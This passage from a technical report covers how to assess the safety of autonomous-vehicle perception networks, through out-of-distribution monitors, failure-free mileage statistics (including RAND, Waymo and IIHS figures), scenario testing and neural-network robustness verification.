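**Density-based methods** compare each new image with the training data. A network turns each training image into a list of features, often several hundred numbers, and the team fits a probability distribution to these lists. The monitor flags a new image if its features have very low density under that distribution. A simple version, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the features are from the nearest class average, relative to their usual spread. For a feature that averages 10, a value of 16 is suspicious if the feature normally varies by 2, but ordinary if it varies by 6. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) takes the features from large general-purpose vision networks, so the monitor needs no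 access to the car's own perception network. It tries several descriptions of the training data, from its average feature list to mixtures of bell curves.

Ensemble methods train several networks on the same task, each from a different random start, and run all of them on every image. If all five networks in an ensemble give a pedestrian probability of about 0.95, the image passes. If they give 0.95, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, the disagreement triggers an alarm. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

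Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods built on a trained classifier measure the wrong thing. Low confidence means the network cannot choose between its known classes, which also happens with a familiar but blurred pedestrian at dusk. Distant features mean the network represents the image unusually, but it may represent a new object just like a familiar one. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a more "normal" score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance.

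Li and colleagues found that even a classifier trained on both the familiar and the unfamiliar images could not fully separate difficult cases using the network's features. A better distance measure could not fix this, because the features lack the necessary information. They also report that ensembles and larger models do not remove the problem. Their experiments use general image collections. Features from a network trained on much broader data, as in Keser and colleagues' approach, may preserve more of the relevant differences.

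### Results on driving and landing images

A common benchmark figure is FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that pass the monitor when its threshold is set so that 95% of normal images pass. Although FPR stands for "false positive rate", the figure measures missed detections. The threshold fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%.

Monitors vary widely in how well they detect unfamiliar images. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) treats Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes, as normal and images from Indian roads as unfamiliar. A density model missed 0.79% of the Indian images, and a method that compares each image with its nearest training examples missed 0.85%. Two methods that rely on a network's estimate of its own uncertainty missed 93.96% and 99.67%. The worse of these had an AUROC of 9.51%, so it rated the Indian image as more normal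 than the Cityscapes one in about nine out of ten pairs. The low miss rates call for some caution because the two collections also come from different cameras, and a monitor could score well by recognising the camera without recognising anything dangerous.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out another gap in benchmarks for object detectors. AUROC and FPR95 do not show whether the system overlooks an unknown object, such as a camel. A monitor that checks only the objects a detector reports cannot flag one the detector misses.

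The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues measures whether the monitors reject the images on which the network is wrong, which is what the assessor most needs to know. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic landing images, by a strict standard for how closely it had to locate the runway. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach cone. Another looked for unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges in the image. The third rejected detections when values inside the network lay outside the ranges seen in correct detections. The table shows their results, recalculated as shares of wrong and correct images.

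| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors reject about half of the errors, but also 39% of the correct images. The error rate on the remaining images is still 17.7%. The image-statistics monitor did hardly better than rejecting images at random. The cone monitor looks just as weak, but another reason to use it is that nobody has evidence that the network works outside the cone, even if it happens to be right there. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many usable images for safety-critical use.

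When images were artificially degraded with mild noise, the image-statistics monitor rejected 99.8% of them, although the network was still right on 68%. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network's error rate rose to 38.6%, and the monitor missed about 85% of the errors.

A monitor trained on the network's actual mistakes can do better. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) trains a monitor to predict whether a detector has missed a person, by comparing the detector's internal features with those of a general vision network. On everyday photographs, at a 5% false-alarm setting, the detector found 84.5% of the people in images the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without the monitor. Three standard out-of-distribution (OOD) methods reached only about 65%. Some of the gain may come from rejecting crowded pictures, where a miss is more likely. On unfamiliar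 images, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the detector found on average only 34.2% of the people in accepted images, so the monitor accepted many images on which the detector failed.

### When such detection can be learned at all

These defects may not be temporary, as theory gives some reason to doubt that a general solution exists. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no learning method can succeed for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. The method trains only on familiar examples, so it has to infer where they end. If the two kinds of data overlap, some inputs could belong to either. The paper concludes that different settings need different detectors.

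Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that OOD detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples. It becomes learnable if a known minimum distance τ separates the two kinds of input. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. The method works with enough examples, but one can say in advance how many are enough only if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size.

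The minimum distance is a reasonable assumption for a camel but a poor one for the weather. Rain of 2.4 mm an hour is inside the city car's ODD and rain of 2.6 mm is outside it, but the images look the same. A detector trained on images from inside the ODD cannot tell them apart, so the car needs to measure the rain. OOD detection is better suited to inputs far from anything in the training data, which a written list of conditions is also most likely to omit.

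### Why a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high

FPR95 is measured at a threshold that flags 5% of normal frames. At 10 frames a second, the city car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a detector at that threshold raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. That is one every two seconds, too often for the car to stop each time.

Most alarms are also false when unfamiliar frames are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of normal frames. In an hour at 10 frames per second, it flags 34 of the 36 unfamiliar frames and 1,798 of the 35,964 normal ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine.

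Requiring several flagged frames in a row may prevent far fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent from frame to frame, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene. With independent errors, 1,800 flagged frames an hour would include three in a row about 4.5 times an hour and five in a row about once in 90 hours. But if low sun or a strange billboard makes the false alarms come in runs of two seconds, the same 1,800 frames form 90 runs an hour, and each run meets both the three-frame and the five-frame requirement.

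The other option is a stricter threshold. At ten frames per second, one false alarm in ten hours means one in 360,000 frames if each flagged frame counts as an alarm. A benchmark result at a 5% false-alarm rate doesn't show how many unfamiliar inputs the detector would miss at this stricter threshold. The assessor should ask for the miss rate at the threshold the car will use, measured on continuous drives.

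### How an ODD definition fails

An ODD can be precisely defined and still be impossible to monitor. ISO requires developers to define attributes so that the system can tell whether it is still inside the ODD, but the standard's scope excludes requirements for monitoring them. In the runway experiment, the ODD requires clear daylight and good weather, but the image collection has no weather or lighting records, so the ODD monitor checked only the approach cone. It could not react when Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, because the fog did not change the position data. The city car has the same problem with grip, which it may detect only when it brakes.

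The training data may not match the ODD either. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images against the approach cone and found only 7,868 (about 64%) inside it. They removed the rest before training. A team that skips this check can report a large data set, a third of which provides little evidence about the conditions it has declared.

ISO allows an ODD to include time limits such as "up to 2 minutes of heavy rain". A car at 70 km/h covers 2.3 km in two minutes, so an ODD with this limit includes heavy rain and needs evidence for it. The car also has to detect a boundary such as a fog bank before reaching it, early enough to slow down, hand over to a driver or stop somewhere safe.

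An assessor can easily miss that an ODD boundary was drawn after the tests. Narrowing an ODD is legitimate, and engineers can calculate which conditions keep a closed-loop proof valid and set the boundary there. But suppose a team tests 1,000 situations ten times each, and the true failure rate in every one is 1 in 1,000. It will see about ten failures, probably in ten different situations. If it then excludes those ten situations from the ODD, it can present 9,900 runs without a failure, although the true failure rate in the remaining situations is still 1 in 1,000. The assessor should ask when the team fixed the boundary and count only later tests towards the failure rate.

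## How much failure-free testing a claimed failure rate requires

Suppose the city car has driven a million miles inside its fixed ODD without a crash. Its crash rate could still be above zero, because a car that crashes once in ten million miles on average would usually produce the same record. The record only makes high crash rates implausible, and a short calculation shows how high a rate must be for that to hold.

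### Three divided by the rate

Let p be the chance of a failure in any one mile. If p stays the same and the miles are independent of one another, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as n grows, and the team can keep driving until it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / p.

A team can claim with 95% confidence that a car's failure rate is below p per mile after about 3/p miles without a failure, because a car with a rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of such a record. The number of miles n comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. A million failure-free miles therefore support a claim that the rate is below 3 failures per million miles, but not a claim of any lower rate. For 99% confidence, the 3.0 becomes 4.6. The same calculation works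 for units other than miles, so 3,000 approaches to an obstacle without a miss support a claimed miss rate below 1 in 1,000.

Failures increase the amount of testing required to support a claimed rate. If the record contains three, the assessor finds the largest expected number of failures, μ, that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing three or fewer. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so μ solves e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.05, which gives μ = 7.75. The upper bound on the failure rate is μ/n, where n is the amount of testing. For two failures μ is 6.30, for one it is 4.74, and for none it is 3.00.

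### Why deaths take hundreds of millions of miles

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. That distance is 3.0 divided by the 2013 rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to 435 million miles.

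Even then, the team would have shown only that its cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% better takes far more driving. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 10.9 deaths and the safer cars about 8.7, a gap of 2.2. But a count that averages 8.7 typically varies by about 3 either way, so the gap is too small to detect reliably. The gap grows in proportion to the miles, while the random variation grows only with their square root. After 5 billion miles, the gap is about 11 deaths and the variation about 6.6, which is just enough for a test at 95% confidence to detect the improvement half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 11 billion miles. For an improvement of 5%, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion.

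A big improvement is much easier to show. If the cars were 80% safer than human drivers, about 580 million miles would be enough. Over that distance, human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average and the cars 1.3. The cars would very likely have two deaths or fewer, while human drivers would have so few only 5% of the time.

Injury rates are also easier to test, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Showing that self-driving cars match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

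A larger fleet would shorten the testing, but RAND's question was what a developer could show before deployment, and a fleet of 100,000 cars is already a deployed product. RAND's longest timescales assume a fleet of 100 cars, which would take 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, calls these timescales "just silly" because the assumed fleet is so small. He correctly calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years.

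### The argument from 1993

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument in 1993 about airliner software, which had a target accident probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published a similar argument about life-critical software the same year.

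Jones quotes a message in which Strigini says that he and Littlewood found that pre-certification flying added almost nothing to the confidence people already had, and that the other evidence offered could not justify the claimed failure rate either. The problem is worse for perception networks, because the other evidence cannot include a proof that they perceive correctly.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly RAND's distance. For each area, it uses police reports to calculate how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance, weighting districts by how much its cars drive there. The table shows crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, with counts calculated from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes.

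| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1 | 9.5 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 2 | 32.6 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 10.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 1.9 |
| All | 271.3 million | 3 | about 58 |

Three crashes instead of 58 is a 95% reduction. The Poisson upper bound for three events is 7.75, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most 2.9 crashes per 100 million miles, against about 21 for human drivers. That is at least 87% lower, a gap too large to plausibly be luck. Waymo's table also gives a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but this is weak evidence because the record there covers only 8.6 million miles. Average human drivers would also have had no serious crash over that distance about 15% of the time.

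Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and publishes no separate figure for them on this page, saying that its mileage is too small for a statistically significant result. At most three of the crashes in its count can have been fatal, and the fatality rate the record would support depends on how many were. The count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car and those for which the company could not obtain a police report.

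| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even with no deaths, the bound is just above the national rate of 1.09. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes motorways and country roads and counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, whoever caused them. A fair comparison would need the rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes on the same streets. Waymo has published benchmarks of this kind for future use. For now, it offers simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations can't reveal new kinds of crash that a driverless car might cause.

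### IIHS's independent study

Waymo chose the method behind its own figures, so an outside analysis is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published one in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

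Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the pooled human rate, people would have about 2.3 crashes over that distance, so one Waymo crash more or fewer would shift the result by more than 40 percentage points. Waymo's later record for Austin covers 21 million miles and has 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. This is the company's own analysis and counts a different kind of crash, but it suggests that the earlier Austin result was mostly noise.

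Both analyses have biases, some that favor Waymo and some that count against it. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for this, and without the correction its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It doesn't correct the serious-injury benchmark, so any unreported human crashes there would make its cars look worse than they are. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, which makes Waymo look better by comparison. When Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of recent car models only, Waymo's injury claims were still 90% lower over 25 million miles.

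Empty cars also bias injury comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that about half of the driverless vehicles in crashes had nobody on board. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo's record still shows a gap, since crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less common, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. But the bias from empty cars is a reason to trust the airbag figures more than the injury figures.

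### What the mileage does not settle

An assessor of the city car's obstacle detector learns little from any of this. The crash record reflects the performance of the whole system, which includes cameras, lidar, radar, maps, planning software, and staff whom the car can contact when its software is uncertain. If the detector misses a cyclist but the lidar finds him, there is no crash, and the miss doesn't appear in the record. A fleet could therefore have an excellent record with a mediocre camera network, and that record would not be evidence that the same network is safe in a car without lidar.

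The figures also cover only the places and roads where the cars drove. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with hardly any snow. It doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Over those 271.3 million miles Waymo changed its software many times, in some cases through recalls, and its figures pool all versions. Waymo argues that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, which is true. Suppose the current version has driven 20 million miles without a death. From those miles alone, an assessor can claim only that its death rate is no higher than 15 per 100 million miles, a limit 14 times the national rate. Counting all 271.3 million miles assumes that the new version is no worse than the old ones.

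Finally, such a record cannot exist before the cars are on the road, so the first passengers had to rely on other evidence. Waymo says that its crash data do not establish what is safe enough, and that it uses a safety case to decide this before each release.

### Starting from what the assessor already believes

Strigini considers RAND's conclusion correct but its starting point unrealistic. RAND treats the car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. No company would build one without precautions that give some confidence in its safety before the first drive, so the practical question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

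Bayesian inference answers questions of this form. The assessor states a prior, which is a probability for each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. However, few assessors can honestly state a complete prior, and when the record contains no failures the result depends heavily on the prior's details. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some engineering goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least favourable result.

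With a clean record, the worst case is easy to picture. The confident part of the belief sits exactly at the goal ε. The remaining doubt, 1 − θ, sits just above the rate p that the company wants to claim, because a car only slightly worse than the claim is the hardest to expose by driving. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

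Suppose the claimed rate p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal of being a hundred times safer, so ε is 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The probability of driving 69 million miles without a death is 0.99 for a car that meets the goal and 0.47 for a car at the human rate. After that many miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is 0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) = 0.95. The assessor therefore needs only a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the goal needs 476 million miles.

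One death changes the picture completely. The figures for one death in the table come from applying their formula to the same claim.

| Miles needed to claim the human death rate with 95% confidence | No deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's approach, mileage only | 275 million | 435 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

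The jump occurs because the least favourable prior changes. The assessor was confident only that the rate was at most ε, so the true rate could be close to zero, which would make a death nearly impossible. After a death, the worst-case reading is therefore that the assessor's doubt was justified. Zhao and colleagues consider the extra caution to be in the public interest, though a company that had planned on 69 million miles would welcome it less.

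The method also applies to new software. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, which supported the claim, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. The same calculation applies when the cars move to another city.

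The calculation is worthless if the 90% prior is unjustified, because an assessor who starts with 95% confidence in the goal can make the claim with no driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simpler safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, on verification results for the network, and on how often similar systems turned out to be sound. A proof can therefore reduce the testing needed but not replace it, and the reduction depends on how confident the assessor is that the proof's assumptions hold on the road.

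### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Most ordinary miles contain nothing difficult, so developers prefer to stage difficult situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 10,000 miles. Staging this 3,000 times without a collision shows, with about 95% confidence, that the chance of a collision is at most 1 in 1,000, so this scenario would cause at most one collision per 10 million miles. Meeting 3,000 such pedestrians in ordinary traffic would take about 30 million miles.

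The saving depends on the 10,000-mile figure. If pedestrians step out once in 2,000 miles, the risk is five times higher, even though every test passed. As with the rainy nights, the overall failure rate depends on how often each type of scenario occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that current practice usually lacks these frequencies. Without them, testers cannot estimate the remaining risk, and they have only coverage targets to tell them when to stop, which do not give a failure rate.

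Scenario tests are not always better at finding faults than sampling ordinary driving. Suppose a team has 10,000 tests and 100 types of scenario, and the detector's only fault lies in one type. Spreading the tests evenly puts 100 of them on that type. Sampling ordinary driving puts about 10 there if the type makes up 0.1% of real driving, but about 1,000 if it makes up 10%. The faults that scenario tests uncover may also matter little. In a study of large IBM software systems, more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing them hardly changed the failure rate.

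Deaths are so rare that staged tests also take too long. To hold the pedestrian scenario to a tenth of the national death rate, the team would need about 275,000 trials without a death, which would take more than five years at one trial every ten minutes, day and night. Most such testing therefore happens in simulation, so the team must also check whether the system fails as often there as on the road. In an example from the 2025 paper, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25%). The team wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other but reaches only 83%, so it has to improve the simulator. Passing such a check is weaker evidence than it looks, because similar rates can come from quite different failures, and the road sample will usually contain no events as rare as deaths.

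### Testing the perception component separately

The assessor's question is about one component, which takes a manageable amount of testing. In the example from *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km with stationary objects on a straight road. Showing this by driving alone would take 300,000 km without a collision. Alternatively, one can measure how often such objects appear and how often the detector fails to report one in time. If there is fewer than one object per 100 km and the detector fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, the collision rate is below 0.01 × 0.001, or one per 100,000 km. The chances of error add up, so 97.5% confidence in each number gives 95% confidence in the result. Showing the detector's failure rate at 97.5% confidence takes about 3,700 objects without a failure.

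Finding 3,700 objects by driving around would take at least 370,000 km, which saves no driving. Testers can drive less by placing objects deliberately or reusing recordings. They can also repeat less testing by keeping the count of objects when the network changes and the detector's result when the road changes.

The method uses a detector's lowest miss rate in any single frame as an upper bound on the probability that it misses an object in every frame. This bound is valid however the errors are related. If a detector has 17 frames in which to see an object and misses it 1% of the time in each, the bound is 1%, and the other 16 frames do not lower it. Multiplying the miss rates as if they were independent would give 10⁻³⁴, which is not credible because misses in consecutive frames often share a cause. To reach a bound of 1 in 1,000, the detector must have a miss rate that low at one distance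 at least, and the test must measure it there.

The result also depends on a model of the rest of the car. The example assumes that speed is constant, brakes are perfect, obstacles are stationary and needless braking is harmless, which is false in traffic. The objects in the test must also resemble those on the road. Passing 3,700 trials with cardboard boxes and traffic cones doesn't establish how reliably a detector would find a dark tyre on wet asphalt at night.

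## What a certificate against small pixel changes proves

The 3,700 staged trials test a detector on individual images, and the next image on the road will differ a little from all of them. A robustness certificate is a proof, or a bound that holds with high confidence, that the network's output stays the same for every change to one photograph up to a given size. It covers infinitely many images, but all of them are close to that photograph. It doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian in pixels, because it only has to show that the output doesn't change.

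### Norm balls and interval bounds

A norm measures how far apart two images are. The maximum norm, written ℓ∞, takes the largest change to any single pixel value. All images within distance ε of an image x form a norm ball, {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so the ball with ε = 2/255 contains every image in which no value differs from x by more than two grey levels. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 ball can include images with a large change to a few pixels as well as images with a tiny change to all of them.

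Suppose a network takes a two-pixel image, computes the score 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.1, and outputs "obstacle" when the score is positive. Interval bound propagation, the simplest verification method, replaces each pixel value with a range, then calculates the range of each later value in the network, ending with the score. The table shows these ranges around the image x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4.

| Quantity | No change | Changes up to 0.05 | Changes up to 0.1 |
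|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Score | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

With pixel changes of up to 0.05, the score stays positive, which certifies the answer. With changes of up to 0.1, the score can fall to −0.1, and the image x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 actually produces this failure. The limit for the original image is 0.075, where the lowest score is exactly zero.

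### Branch and bound

Interval bounds are exact here because each pixel enters the calculation once. In a real network, thousands of neurons share the same pixels, and the ranges become too wide. With one more neuron, the score in the example could be 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.2) − 0.1. For changes up to 0.05, the first maximum lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the second between 0 and 0.1. The worst combination gives 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.2, so the method cannot certify the image. But no image produces that combination, because the first maximum is 0.1 only when x₁ − x₂ = 0.1, and then the second is zero.

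Branch and bound removes this error by splitting the problem into cases, here according to whether the new neuron is active. If x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.2, the neuron outputs zero and the score is 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.2, the score is 0.5 − (x₁ − x₂), which lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The score is positive in both cases, so the image is certified, and the exact minimum is 0.1.

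With unlimited time, the method always ends in a proof or a counterexample, but thirty neurons that can each be on or off give about a billion cases. Verification tools bound each case and split only those the bounds leave undecided. The strongest tool, α,β-CROWN, bounds each neuron with linear functions of the pixels instead of fixed ranges, which keeps track of how different neurons depend on the same pixels. It also processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

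### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works at any size. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and returns the class that wins the vote. Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning class on one noisy copy. If p is above one half, the vote stays the same for every image within Euclidean distance

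R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has the share p of its area.

The formula comes from the worst case for this p, a network with a flat boundary between the two answers at distance t from the image. Noisy copies land on the correct side with probability Φ(t/σ), so t = σΦ⁻¹(p). If the image moves towards the boundary by less than t, more than half of the copies still land on the correct side. With a boundary of any other shape and the same p, the image can move at least as far before the majority answer changes.

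For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the change is spread evenly over them, each may move by 0.58/√150,528 ≈ 0.0015, which is 0.38 of one grey level in 255. If it is spread evenly over only a 10×10 pixel patch, each value in the patch may move by about 8.6 grey levels.

This guarantee is statistical, since nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. The team has to estimate it from samples, as it would a failure rate. If 688 noisy copies all receive the same class, the team can claim with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. Even 100,000 unanimous copies would raise R only to about 0.95. The certificate also applies to the vote, not to the original network. A car that took 688 votes on each of ten frames a second would have to run its network 6,880 times a second. The noise is also heavy, at about 64 grey levels,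 so the network has to be trained to classify noisy images.

### What the verifiers can handle

Developers of exact and bounding tools have compared them every year since 2020 on the same problems, hardware and time limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the image networks.

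| Network | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, everyday photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
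| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet the winner left 77 of the 200 transformer problems undecided. This is partly because the benchmark's organisers had removed the easy cases. Transformers also contain more complicated operations than VGG-16's simple on-off neurons. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, described verifiers as limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of inputs that may change. The VGG-16 result goes beyond that description, since its problems range from changing one pixel to changing every value, but there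 are only 18 of them.

The modest colour image from the first section has 1.8 million values, and the benchmark closest to it in size is the Collins Aerospace one. All six answers on that benchmark were counterexamples, which require finding only one bad image, whereas a proof has to rule out bad images everywhere in the ball.

The competition also includes an object detector, a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core and an input of 52 by 52 pixels. At least one predicted box must still identify the right object after any permitted change. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

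Verification tools do best on networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, has five inputs, all physical quantities. Engineers can therefore write requirements for whole regions of flight instead of single images. The original verification of the 186 ACAS Xu problems took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved each problem within about two minutes.

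Developers can also train image networks to be easier to certify, but this lowers their accuracy. One of the competition's networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the network's answer is correct and remains so under changes up to 2/255. A network trained for changes up to 8/255 classifies only 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% are certified. Undecided images count as uncertified, so the certified shares are lower bounds. For one wider network, 1,433 of 10,000 images were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 17 days of computing.

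An assessor also has to trust the verifier. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network on it, but they can't check a claimed proof this way. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and received full marks because nobody found a counterexample, but the organisers scored ten of its answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. Even α,β-CROWN had one incorrect answer, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check.

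Many verifiers also treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round results, so the verdict on a case very close to the boundary can change with the software version.

### Certificates for a runway detector

A detector that draws boxes needs a different requirement from a classifier, because its boxes can move a little without harm. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

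*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) certifies an experimental runway detector in two steps. A standard verifier first calculates a range for each of the four coordinates of the predicted box. The method then finds the lowest IoU with the true box that these ranges allow, which must be at least 0.5 for certification.

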